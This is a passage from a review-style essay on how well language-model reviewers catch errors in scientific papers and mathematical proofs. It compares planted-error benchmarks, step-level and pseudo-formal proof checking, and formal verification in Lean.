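z = |effect of damaging edits − effect of harmless edits| / standard deviation of the harmless effect

averaged over the three measures. The artificial reviewer scored 1.70, and the best real one 0.13.

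This comparison somewhat overstates the case, because the artificial reviewer's output varies unusually little. Real reviews changed a great deal even when only the surface of the paper was edited, and depending on the system, the reviews of the original and edited versions shared only 27% to 57% of the points made in either one. A system could therefore react to a modest share of the errors without noticeably moving the average. The edits meant to introduce errors were also imperfect, though human annotators judged that about 90% of them damaged the paper's soundness.

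A later test on many of the same papers suggests that systems do catch some of these errors. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, took 115 of the papers, each in three damaged versions, and counted how often reviews listed the inserted error as a weakness. Their system, also called ProReviewer, is a small model that works as an agent and keeps a log of the paper's claims, marking each as supported, weak, invalid or still to be verified. Every strength and weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log.

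| System (parameters in its model) | Findings | Results | Conclusions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer (8 billion) | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 (397 billion) | 9% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
| TreeReview (397 billion) | 10% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| DeepReview (8 billion) | 3% | 2% | 9% | 5% |

Most of ProReviewer's lead over AI-Scientist-v2 comes from detecting altered findings. The detection rates may be slightly high, because GPT-5.4 nano judged whether a review had identified the error, and a human check suggested that about one in eight of the detections it accepted were wrong.

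Fang and colleagues used the log to examine 50 missed errors of each kind. In about half of the cases with altered results, the agent had not compared the changed number with the relevant table or figure. It would read in the text that the method beat a baseline and mark the claim as supported, although the table now contradicted it. Of the 50 missed findings, 12 had cause and effect swapped. Both directions usually sound plausible, so a reader has to work out from the experiment's design which one it could have shown.

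Altered conclusions were different. In 44% of the missed cases, the log did record the problem, but the final review left it out in favor of other weaknesses, such as missing baselines. ProReviewer reported 27% of the altered conclusions and missed 73%, so the share that it noticed was about

27% + 0.44 × 73% ≈ 59%

With a sample of 50, the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points. Even so, the agent detected about twice as many of these errors as it reported.

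### How much the review format explains

Low detection rates in reviews may mainly reflect the format. A referee has limited space and is supposed to concentrate on what matters most, so a missing comment doesn't prove that the model failed to detect the problem. Dycke and Gurevych partly accept this argument, so they measured average changes in reviews rather than looking for mentions of each error. ProReviewer's training may also have encouraged omissions. It rewarded complete reviews, technical depth, comments tied to specific parts of the paper, and scores close to those of human referees, but had no separate reward for catching errors.

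The objection is largely right for altered conclusions, as the log shows, but weaker for altered results. If ProReviewer missed 71% of altered results and skipped the necessary comparison in about half of those cases, it never made that comparison for about 35% of all altered results. More space in the review would not have helped with those, but an instruction to cross-check might have, since it can make a model check more passages as well as report more of what it finds. Alharbi's instruction nearly doubled the detection rate, but the two models still missed 78% of the errors.

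Much of that remainder is probably due to the models Alharbi tested, which were well behind the leading ones by 2026. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 caught more than half of the planted errors even with a single prompt, though the errors were different, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

A cleaner test would have the same model review a set of damaged papers, then list the errors in them, and then judge each altered claim with the relevant passages supplied. None of these studies ran all three tasks. The difference in detection rates between the first two tasks would show how much the request matters, and the difference between the last two would show how much the model loses by having to find the problem itself. Any mistakes the model still made in the third task would be failures of judgment.

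Asking the model to report everything it noticed would lower precision, because its log also contains mistaken suspicions. Fang and colleagues had two experts check 172 log entries that ProReviewer had cited in its reviews, and 87% accurately reflected the paper. Most of the inaccurate entries came from misread tables or from explanations the paper never gave. The experts did not check the entries the reviews left out, so it is unclear how many of those describe real problems.

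## Whether errors that invalidate conclusions are harder to find than surface faults

A review system that catches 70% of a paper's errors is of limited use if those it misses include the ones that invalidate the paper's conclusions. That would happen often if invalidating errors were harder to find than surface faults. There are good reasons to expect that they are harder to find, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears, and one large test seems to show the opposite.

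### How to tell whether an error is invalidating

We can test whether an error invalidates a paper's conclusion by correcting it, updating everything that depends on it, and checking whether the central claim still holds at its stated strength. In the invented paper, changing the training time from 3.2 hours to 2.3 affects nothing else. Correcting the choice of settings requires choosing them on other photographs and rerunning the comparison, and the 18% figure has no support until someone does that.

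A one-character error can invalidate a paper's conclusion. Suppose the new method really mislabelled 92 photographs and someone typed 82. With that digit corrected, the method makes 8% fewer errors than the best earlier one, and the abstract is false. In mathematics, a single wrong sign can invalidate a whole proof. But a long muddled passage can be harmless. If the paper spent two pages on the history of the field and confused two old methods that play no part in the experiments, referees would complain, but correcting those pages would not affect either conclusion.

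A surface fault can also invalidate a paper's conclusion. Suppose a paper's only evidence for its main claim is a result described as significant with a p-value of 0.08. A reader can spot the error by reading one sentence, and the claim loses its support.

Sometimes it is unclear what correcting an error would involve. If the methods section contains a wrong formula, the authors may have used the right one and miscopied it, which leaves the claim intact. If they used the wrong one, the results need redoing. The paper alone may not show which happened. A planted error can count as invalidating only if the altered text is treated as a true account of what the authors did. Otherwise, correcting the error would just mean restoring the original sentence, and every claim would still hold.

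### Four premises

The argument that invalidating errors are harder to find has four premises:

1. Each sentence involved looks normal on its own.
2. To notice the error, a reader has to combine passages that are far apart.
3. Seeing that those passages conflict often takes expert knowledge.
4. Only the dependencies show that the error matters.

The unbounded loss in the invented paper fits all four. Its formula looks ordinary, and the theorem's condition that the loss be bounded is in an earlier section. The reader has to know that the formula has no upper limit, and the mismatch matters only because the conclusion attributes the good results to the theorem.

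However, the first three premises could also be true of a harmless error, such as a symbol that changes meaning in an appendix that nothing else uses. The argument therefore also requires that invalidating errors be hidden in these ways more often than other errors are. This may be the case because authors and referees probably check the main results most carefully, so the invalidating errors that reach publication are likely to be well hidden. On the other hand, a central claim usually appears in several places, so an error affecting it can contradict more passages.

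Whether a sentence looks normal also depends on the reader. A newcomer could read about the forty combinations in Appendix C without concern, while a specialist would stop at the words "test photographs". The fourth premise mainly concerns whether readers report an error and how serious they think it is, since they can notice an error without realizing how much depends on it.

### Errors planted to break a claim

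Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, built a benchmark made up entirely of errors meant to invalidate central claims. They started with 623 papers accepted at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and had two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, separately carry out these steps:

1. The model lists the paper's main falsifiable claims.
2. For each claim, it rewrites one or more passages to introduce a conceptual error that undermines the claim. The error has to be plausible, detectable from the text and hard to notice without expertise.
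3. A fresh copy of the model removes edits that introduce no new error, then removes those it expects a model to find easily.
4. Another copy searches the altered paper, knowing that someone has tried to break a claim. If it finds the error, the error is thrown out.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 wrote 13,179 errors in total. After filtering, Xi and colleagues kept one error per paper from each model's set, which left 713 pairs of a paper and an error, 448 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 265 from GPT-5. Of 118 errors checked by hand, 110 were valid.

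One of the altered papers studies reviewers who collude by bidding to review each other's work. It claims that colluders can get themselves assigned up to 30% of the papers they are after without being detected. The assignment depends on a score S, computed from the similarity T between a reviewer's work and the paper, and from b, which is 1 if the reviewer bid for the paper and 0 otherwise. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed one formula:

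Original: S = ½ × T × 2ᵇ

Altered: S = ½ × T + 0.1 × b

For a typical similarity of 0.52, a bid raises the original score from 0.26 to 0.52 but the altered score only to 0.36. Colluders would be much less successful with such weak bids, so the altered method no longer supports the 30% figure. The new formula looks reasonable, and noticing the problem takes some understanding of how such assignments work.

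In the final test, a model receives the paper as a PDF and returns up to ten passages containing serious errors, with the most serious first. The scoring looks only at location. It counts the word changes needed to turn the model's passage into a target passage:

Similarity = 1 − (word changes ÷ words in the longer passage)

The model gets credit if the similarity is above 0.5 for any whole passage or run of sentences within it, or if a language model judges that the two passages match. The scoring ignores the model's explanation, so a model can get credit by quoting the right passage for the wrong reason. The targets also include passages elsewhere in the paper that the edit makes wrong. In the collusion paper, one target is the sentence with the headline 30% claim, so a model could get credit for quoting that sentence even if it missed the formula.

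| Model | First guess | Within three | Within ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek lead in the last column partly because they made more guesses. They typically returned nine passages, while Gemini 2.5 Pro returned four. On a smaller set of computer science papers outside machine learning, GPT-5 found 46.3% within ten guesses.

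The table also bears on the fourth premise. When GPT-5 found the planted error, it ranked that error first in about 23% of cases (9.0 out of 39.1). It returned 8.5 passages on average, so a random order would have put any one of them first about 12% of the time. GPT-5's ranking therefore reflected the importance of the errors, but only weakly. Some of the passages ranked above the planted error may have contained serious natural errors, which would make the ranking better than it looks.

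### How much the filtering explains

Every error in FLAWS targets a central claim, so the benchmark has no surface faults to compare them with. A score of 39.1% shows that these errors are hard to find, but that may be because Xi and colleagues removed the easy ones.

GPT-5 rated 81% of its own valid errors as too easy to find, and the program dropped them without testing those ratings. Of the 1,358 errors that reached the last filter, GPT-5 found 726 (53%) in a single search, although it had written them to be subtle and predicted that they would be hard to find. The program dropped those 726 too. The search was easier because GPT-5 had the source files and had been told that someone had tampered with a claim.

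The errors written by Gemini 2.5 Pro allow a rough estimate of how much this last filter lowered GPT-5's score, because GPT-5 had no part in filtering them. Gemini 2.5 Pro found and removed 1,411 of 2,971 errors, or 47.5%. GPT-5 found 44.0% of those in the final test set. If it would also have found every error that Gemini 2.5 Pro removed, its rate without the last filter would have been

47.5% + 0.525 × 44.0% ≈ 71%

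If the removed errors were no easier for GPT-5 than the rest, the rate would have stayed at 44%. The true figure is probably between 44% and 71%, so filtering may explain much of the low score. Even at 71%, GPT-5 would have missed more than a quarter of the errors. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

Xi and colleagues examined errors from before and after filtering and found four main reasons for removal: trivial mathematics, a direct contradiction within the paper, an obviously unworkable method, or a conflict with a well-known principle. The removed errors targeted central claims, as did the surviving ones. Errors meant to do similar damage therefore varied widely in difficulty, and some were easy to find because they were so conspicuous.

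### Small mathematical edits

The benchmark that Nguyen and colleagues used to compare OpenAIReview with a single prompt seems to reverse the expected order. They planted 3,365 errors in 74 papers from eight fields, including mathematics, econometrics and genomics, and ran the strongest models on 24 of the papers. The errors are of four kinds:

- Local mathematical edits, such as a flipped sign, a shifted index or a changed number. Nguyen and colleagues call these surface errors.
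- False claims, such as a theorem about continuous functions that has lost the condition it needs.
- Faulty reasoning in proofs, such as a circular argument or a missing case.
- Experimental errors, such as swapping cause and effect, misreading a statistical result, or reporting only the best of several runs.

A system gets credit only if it quotes the altered text and a language model judges that its explanation identifies the planted error. The table shows the share of errors found with GPT-5.5.

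| Planted error | Single prompt | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental error | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Local mathematical edit | 45.8% | 47.3% |

The paper's introduction gives different figures for faulty reasoning, 36.8% and 68.4%, and its appendix doesn't explain the difference. The table's figures fit the main text's statement that OpenAIReview gained 10 to 18 points on the three kinds of prose error. Either way, the category is small. Every system's rate for it in the table is a multiple of 10%, which suggests as few as ten errors, while 36.8% and 68.4% match 7 and 13 out of 19. The table's other three rows are more reliable.

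Most of the local edits are not surface faults, though they may look like them. During construction, a second model kept an edit only if the altered text looked well formed on its own and conflicted with evidence, usually elsewhere in the paper. If someone changes 0.5 to 0.25 in an equation, a reader may have to find another use of the same quantity to notice. Some of the experimental errors, by contrast, are visible in a single sentence. One example treats a p-value of 0.20 as strong evidence of an effect, which anyone who knows what a p-value is can reject.

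Models most often missed errors that look normal by themselves, so the results fit the first premise better than they seem to. But they don't show whether invalidating errors are harder to find. A changed index could invalidate the main theorem or affect only a side remark, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't record whether a central claim depended on the altered text.

The order may also hold only for the strongest models. With four cheaper models, OpenAIReview found 49% to 68% of each type of mathematical edit, about 49% of false claims and experimental errors, and 54% of faulty reasoning. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the error counts in the separate rows don't add up to the stated total.

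### Reading with a running summary

OpenAIReview checks a paper one passage at a time, in passages of up to about 8,000 characters. It gives the model each passage along with the five before it, the two after it and the running summary. The prompt lists eight things to check, including wrong formulas, symbols that contradict their definitions, and claims that go beyond what the paper has shown. The prompt also includes an instruction to look for an innocent explanation in the context before reporting a problem.

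The summary may grow to 4,000 tokens or a tenth of the paper's length, whichever is larger. It keeps assumptions but leaves out proof details and experimental results. In the invented paper, it should therefore include the theorem's condition that the loss is bounded. When the model reaches Section 4, it then has both that condition and the conflicting formula for the loss. The summary would probably omit the count of 82, so the method is less suited to checking a number in the conclusion against a distant table.

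The summary helps with prose errors but does little for local edits, probably because many local edits need something it doesn't provide, such as working through the algebra. That would have been harder for the models with their reasoning mode off. Nguyen and colleagues explain the difference by saying that prose errors can depend on distant text, while a model can already detect local edits from nearby text. But if nearby text were enough, the models should have found more than 45.8% of the local edits with the single prompt. They may also have missed some because the prompt tells them to ignore trivial points and formatting, and a shifted index can easily pass for a misprint.

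Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that the main advantage of systems like OpenAIReview is that they make more comments. The researchers compare an average of 19 comments per paper with 3.7 for a single prompt, but the two averages come from different models. When both methods used GPT-5.5 on a set of weaker conference papers, OpenAIReview averaged about 22 comments and the single prompt about 7. But extra comments alone don't explain why the gains were almost entirely on prose errors. Nguyen and colleagues did not run OpenAIReview without the summary, so the contribution of each part is unknown. On the three mathematics papers in the smaller set, GPT-5.5 did worse with OpenAIReview, finding 62.1% of the errors compared with 79.3% with a single prompt.

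Pooling the errors found by all six models under OpenAIReview raised recall to 83.3%, against 71.6% for GPT-5.5 alone. The other five models were weaker overall but found many of the errors that GPT-5.5 missed, so how hard an error is to find depends partly on the model. Only about one in six of these errors was missed by every model. Pooling also combines the models' false alarms, which this test did not count.

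### Distance, knowledge and consequence

Some evidence suggests that distance makes errors harder to find. It would explain why both models in Alharbi's audit did best on invalid p-values and missed every reversed trend, though the two kinds of error also differ in other ways.

In FLAWS, however, errors spread across a paper were easier to find than errors in the results alone. In the last filter, GPT-5 found 18 of 25 errors that altered the introduction, methods and results together, but only 100 of 257 that altered just the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 43 of 86 and 158 of 469, respectively. The spread-out errors were perhaps easier to find because each altered passage gave the model another chance to notice something odd. Each one also gave the scoring another target to match. The distance between a passage and the evidence against it probably matters most when that evidence is in only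 one place.

The best evidence on errors that take subject knowledge to detect comes from misdescriptions of cited work. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics and general matters such as consistency. One citation error changed a cited paper's maximum energy for a type of cosmic ray to a minimum. The altered sentence reads smoothly, so a reader has to know the subject or open the source to see that it is wrong.

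With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 18% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 58% in machine learning. It also did better in machine learning on the other three kinds of error, but only by 12 to 16 points. Zubeldia and colleagues offer two explanations for the larger gap in citation errors. General knowledge of the field was enough to catch 14 of the 45 errors in machine learning, but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The models also seemed to have learned more of the machine-learning literature, since they caught more of the errors that should have required reading the source.

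The researchers' own review system, Skepthical, downloads the cited papers and checks statements against them. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, where no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning it found 53%, slightly fewer than the best systems that worked without the sources. Looking up the sources helped where the model lacked the knowledge, as one would expect if missing knowledge was the obstacle. However, these results cover only citations, and a model might lack other expertise that cited papers would not supply.

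The four premises leave out calculation. In astrophysics, letting Claude Opus 4.7 run code, with the same instructions, raised its detection of mathematical errors from 55% to 71% and of numerical errors from 79% to 91%. A reader with every relevant passage and all the necessary knowledge may still miss an error if they don't do the calculation. This test also gives another reason to doubt that small mathematical edits are always the hardest to find. Even when the only instruction was to write a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 74% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics and 78% in machine learning, more than it found of the citation or general errors. A third of the edits were deliberately blatant, which would have helped.

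There is much less evidence on whether errors that invalidate conclusions are harder to find. Zubeldia and colleagues graded the errors they inserted as subtle, clear or blatant, and detection rates generally rose from subtle to blatant. But the grades mostly describe how far an edit departs from the original, and a large departure can be harmless. One blatant error changed the number of dwarf galaxies in an abstract from 14 to 140, which doesn't affect the paper's conclusions because the analysis used 14. A subtle error doubled a coefficient in an equation, which could affect the conclusions far more if later results used that equation.

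Other benchmarks mix errors of different importance. Biswas and colleagues had two people inspect 35 errors planted for a test of the AAAI reviewer. Both thought that a review should raise 22 of them and that 9 were too minor to mention, and they disagreed about the other 4. It is also unclear how well planted errors represent the ones that authors make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which presents a benchmark of 100 planted errors, lists this as its most important limitation. If authors and referees catch the more visible mistakes in main results, the invalidating errors left in published papers may be harder to find than a random sample of planted ones.

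There is therefore some evidence that distance and missing knowledge make errors harder to find, but none of these tests isolates the effect of whether a conclusion depends on the error. Researchers could test this by planting the same kind of error twice in one paper, once where a central claim depends on it and once where nothing does. The evidence against each error would have to be equally far from it and take the same knowledge to understand. If models found both errors equally often, invalidating a conclusion would not in itself affect how easily an error is found. Models might even find the invalidating error more often, since a model that starts from the abstract and traces what its claims depend on would reach that error and might never look at the other.

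## Checking long proofs

A theorem depends on almost every line of its proof, so one wrong line can leave it unproved. Each later line takes the earlier ones as given, so the lines after a mistake may still be correct deductions. A checker that misses the mistake may then find nothing wrong in the rest of the proof.

### A lemma used outside its hypotheses

Take the lemma that if a prime number p divides a², then p divides a. Suppose a paper uses it to prove that √12 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it:

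1. Suppose √12 = a/b, where no whole number above 1 divides both a and b.
2. Then a² = 12b², so 12 divides a².
3. By the lemma, 12 divides a, so a = 12c for some whole number c.
4. Substituting gives 144c² = 12b², so b² = 12c² and 12 divides b².
5. By the lemma, 12 divides b.
6. So 12 divides both a and b, which contradicts line 1, and no such fraction exists.

The lemma requires a prime, and 12 is not prime. For example, 12 divides 36 but not 6. So line 3 is unjustified, and line 5 repeats the mistake. The algebra in line 4 is right, and line 6 follows from the lines before it.

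The theorem is true, and a similar proof works if it uses the prime 3 in place of 12. But if we replace 12 with 4 throughout, and 144 with 16, the same six lines "prove" that √4 is irrational, although √4 = 2. A reader who only follows the algebra can't tell the two cases apart.

Models make this kind of mistake in their own proofs. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examines eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for questions from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' unpublished research. One question was whether two probability distributions from quantum field theory are equivalent, meaning that they assign probability zero to the same events. The model's proof relied on the claim, described there as "a fundamental result", that one of them is equivalent to a simpler distribution.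 That claim is false in three dimensions, but the rest of the proof follows correctly from it.

All eight proofs relied on at least one unjustified claim. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built a detector that searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then asked a second model whether the claim needed a proof. It caught unjustified claims in four proofs but missed those in the other four, which contained no such phrases. In one of the missed cases, the model that wrote the proof applied a real theorem to a setting the theorem doesn't cover, much like line 3 above. To catch that, a checker has to know the theorem's conditions and compare them with the case at hand. Eight proofs from an older model aren't enough to estimate how often this happens, but they show why a checker can't rely on searching for suspicious wording.

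### False theorems, repairable gaps and misprints

A reader who finds a wrong line still has to work out how it affects the theorem. With √4, the theorem is false, so the proof can't be repaired. With √12, the proof has a gap that can be closed by using the prime 3 instead. Writing 114c² for 144c² in line 4 would be a misprint, since a reader could work out the correct number from the equations around it.

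When a proof turns out to contain an error, its authors sometimes don't know whether the theorem is still true. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) collects notes that mathematicians attached to corrected papers. One note, on a paper about dynamical systems, reports a mistake in the calculations for a lemma and says that the main results are unchanged. Another, on a paper about real algebraic surfaces, explains that a lemma's proof overlooked one of two equations. This error leaves the main result unproved, and the note says that its truth is now unknown.

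*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a benchmark of errors in mathematics papers. The benchmark counts an error as a typo only if a reader with the expected background can infer the single correct fix from the paper, without repairing an argument or weakening a claim.

### Asking for errors, or making the model justify each step

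The simplest method is to give a model the whole proof and ask what is wrong with it. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested this on 21 research-level proofs, mostly answers to First Proof questions, that experts had judged valid or invalid. The model rejected 8 of the 10 invalid proofs. The two it accepted contained rigorous-looking false claims from areas where the model was weak.

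Sun's alternative doesn't begin by asking whether a step is wrong. The model has to write out the full justification for the step, and a failure to do so raises suspicion. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The model divides the proof into steps and marks each one as open.
2. For an open step, it writes a longer derivation that reaches the same statement by the same route. It lists separately what it takes from the proof, what it takes from the literature, and which routine rules it uses.
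3. It marks the step as verified only if the derivation is complete and every outside result has either a proof or a precise citation. It can split a step that covers too much.
4. It marks the step as flawed only if it can point to something definite, such as a false statement or a theorem whose conditions don't hold. It then tries to defend the step, and reopens it if the problem is only an unstated convention.
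5. It accepts the proof once it has verified every step. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw, or if it resumes work five times in a row without progress.

In the proof about √12, the model would have to give "12 is prime" as a reason for line 3, and it could not justify that claim.

This procedure rejected all 10 invalid proofs but also failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. One of these three concerned a group that specialists assume is linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. The model relied only on the general definition, which doesn't guarantee linearity, and did not add the assumption. An expert referee would not have raised the point, though stating the assumption might have helped a student.

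The procedure's gain over asking directly is two proofs, too few to estimate how much better it is. The three failures show that a checker requiring a reason for everything will also reject correct proofs that omit reasons which are common knowledge in the field.

### Pseudo-formalization

The method that Barkallah and colleagues propose also divides a proof into parts, but it first rewrites the proof so that each part can stand alone. They call the rewritten form pseudo-formal, because it borrows the structure of a computer-checked proof while staying in ordinary mathematical language. Each part, or module, has three components:

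module = (premises, conclusion, proof of the conclusion)

A dependency graph records which other modules' conclusions each module uses. It must contain no loops, since a loop would make the argument circular. A second structure records which assumptions each module inherits. For example, if a section begins "let S be a finite set", every lemma in that section may use this assumption without repeating it.

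The check has four stages:

1. A model translates the proof into modules. It can also compare the translation with the original and fix any differences.
2. The model checks each module separately. It sees all the premises in force, along with the conclusions of the modules that this one uses, which it takes as correct.
3. Another call to the model collects the reported problems and decides which ones count, according to how strict the user wants the check to be.
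4. The program repeats the process several times and rejects the proof if any run rejects it.

Barkallah and colleagues illustrate this with an AI-written solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An early result shows that a certain set cannot contain both a nonzero number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma uses this result as if it showed that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. A reader of the original solution has to remember exactly what the early result established, whereas the pseudo-formal version places its conclusion beside the proof that misuses it. The model caught the error in the pseudo-formal version.

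Each check also stays short, however long the proof, if the modules are small and each uses only a few others. This should help if models reason worse over long inputs. The translation is the weak point, because a model that rewrites a proof may fix an error without mentioning it or introduce a new one, and the later stages use only the rewritten version.

On Hard2Verify, a set of 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, pseudo-formalization and direct questioning both found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but pseudo-formalization raised 28% fewer false alarms. The two methods did differ in recall on full research papers.

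### Errors that authors later corrected

For ArxivMathGradingBench, Barkallah and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for mathematics papers from 2023 to 2025 that had a corrected version. They kept those whose revision notes mention fixing a flawed lemma, theorem or proposition, and checked these by hand until they had 100 papers with 109 errors. The errors occurred naturally, unlike the small edits that Nguyen and colleagues planted. The model receives the uncorrected version as a PDF and lists places where the mathematics may be wrong.

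Pseudo-formalization found more of the known errors than direct questioning did, but after eight runs with pooling, both methods still missed roughly 40% of them. Both also reported several problems per paper that were not among the known errors, though some may be real errors that the authors never mentioned.

The 40% is for GPT-5.4 mini, a small model. On 35 of the papers, Barkallah and colleagues also tried the full GPT-5.4 and the even smaller nano version, and pseudo-formalization beat direct questioning with all three. As in FLAWS, the score depends only on where the model locates an error, not on its explanation.

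A second, smaller test requires the model to identify the specific errors in a proof. FirstProofGradingBench contains 16 AI-written proofs of First Proof questions, 13 flawed and 3 correct, on which all the human referees agreed. Their reports identify 24 distinct errors. With GPT-5.5 and web search, a single run of pseudo-formalization had a recall of 66% and a precision of 77%, compared with 54% and 76% for direct questioning. The difference in recall amounts to only about three of the 24 errors.

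Repeated runs raised the recall of pseudo-formalization to 71% but barely changed the recall of direct questioning. A model that reads a whole proof seems to overlook the same errors each time.

MathErrataBench, which the K2 Team presents in *K2-Horizon*, is larger and tests much newer models. It contains 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, the study of methods for computing approximate answers. The 717 known issues come mainly from corrections that authors made in later versions. Each model read the full source text of each paper once and listed the issues it found, with a location, explanation and severity for each. GPT-5.6 Luna then decided which reports matched the known issues.

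The K2 Team grades severity by how much repair an issue needs. A minor issue has a short, routine fix that leaves every substantive claim as strong as before. A moderate issue requires a new but contained argument, or a limited weakening of a claim. A serious issue has no known repair, or can be fixed only with an essentially new proof or a major reduction in what the paper establishes.

The table shows results for seven of the eleven models.

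| Model | All issues found | Serious issues found | Papers with every issue found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | 95.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 83.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8% | 80.9% | 24.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.9% | 78.7% | 16.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 89.4% | 17.0% |
| K2-Horizon (largest version) | 35.7% | 55.3% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.6% | 53.2% | 6.0% |

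GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, found 45 of the 47 serious issues. It probably led partly because it reported about 15 issues per paper, while the other models reported between 2 and 7, and the scoring has no penalty for extra reports. The papers have an average of 3.6 known issues each, so most of Astra's reports must have matched nothing on the list or repeated one another. Also, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash ran at a medium reasoning setting, not their highest.

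All eleven models found a larger share of the serious issues than of all issues. This is evidence against the idea that the most damaging errors are the hardest to find, at least among errors that somebody eventually noticed. The evidence is limited because severity here depends on the repair an issue needs, regardless of whether it affects a main theorem, so a serious issue could be in a side result.

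Performance also varied with the kind of issue. The average model found 53% of the broken proof steps but only 44% of the missing or violated premises, the category that covers misused lemmas. One such proof applies an operator to an input that may lie outside the operator's domain. The average model found only 35% of the sentences in the surrounding text that claim more than the mathematics shows. One paper states that shrinking a parameter will make a method converge faster than linearly, but proves only a linear rate for each fixed value. These overclaims matter because a reader may take a paper's conclusion from the text without reading the proof.

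Judging an issue was harder than finding it. In only 12% of the papers, GPT-6 Astra found every known issue and correctly identified its severity and what it affected. Together, the eleven models missed 72 issues, of which 57 were minor and one, a claim in the text, was serious.

### Separating the search for errors from the verdict

A method that searches broadly for errors will report many that don't exist or don't matter. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe OSVerify, a system that first has a model propose as many errors as it can, then has it judge each one separately.

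The model looks for errors in the whole proof, then in each half, then in each quarter, with the full text as context. It judges each proposed error 16 times, deciding whether the error is real and, if so, whether it is minor or substantial enough to invalidate the proof. The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any one proposed error receives, and OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

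The method is based on the assumption that a specific objection is easier to judge than a whole proof. Nie and colleagues tested this on First Proof solutions with gpt-oss-120b. They chose this fairly weak model so that the problems would exceed its abilities. The model ranked a randomly chosen bad case as worse than a randomly chosen good one 68% of the time when it judged whole proofs and 90% of the time when it judged single proposed errors.

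They then compared OSVerify with a vote among 16 ordinary judgments of the whole proof. The table shows the share of invalid proofs each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones.

| Proofs | Vote | OSVerify | OSVerify with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| First Proof (research level) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

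Only the part that judges proposals gets the extra training. Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same proofs they tested on, so all of these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

What the improvement is worth to an expert depends on how rare valid proofs are. If p is the share of proofs that are valid, R the share of invalid proofs that the system rejects, and F the share of valid ones that it rejects, then

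proofs read per valid proof = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (p(1 − F))

If one proof in twenty is valid, an expert without a filter reads 20 proofs for each valid one. With F at 5% and the research-level figures above, the vote lowers this to about 13.8 and OSVerify without extra training to about 9.4. That saves the expert a lot of time, but most of the proofs they read are still invalid.

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with leading commercial models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each presenting a solution to a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's internal models had missed, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions of all 11 papers still held after revision, so a system that rejected every paper with a confirmed mistake would have rejected 11 sound results. The test doesn't measure recall, since nobody knows how many mistakes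 the papers contain.

In another case, OSVerify found a mistake in an early version of a paper that proves the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed it. One case can't show how often reviews miss such mistakes, but it fits the finding that repeating the same kind of review adds little.

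### What a formal proof settles

In all the methods so far, a language model makes the final judgment, and it can be wrong. A proof assistant removes that weakness. Someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small core of the program, called the kernel, checks every step mechanically. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, would reject line 3 of the proof about √12, because the lemma requires a proof that 12 is prime and no such proof exists.

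If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms that the proof uses. The reader no longer has to search the proof for wrong signs or misapplied lemmas. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an article on a company blog, three things remain to check:

- The axioms. Lean's main mathematical library rests on three standard ones. A file can declare others, and anything it declares as an axiom is an assumption. A single command lists every axiom that a theorem uses.
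- The shortcuts. Lean lets authors leave a placeholder where a proof is missing, and everything built on that placeholder then goes through. Some commands also hand part of the checking to the compiler, which means trusting much more code.
- The statement. The kernel checks that the proof establishes what someone wrote in Lean. It has no way to check that this matches the theorem in the paper.

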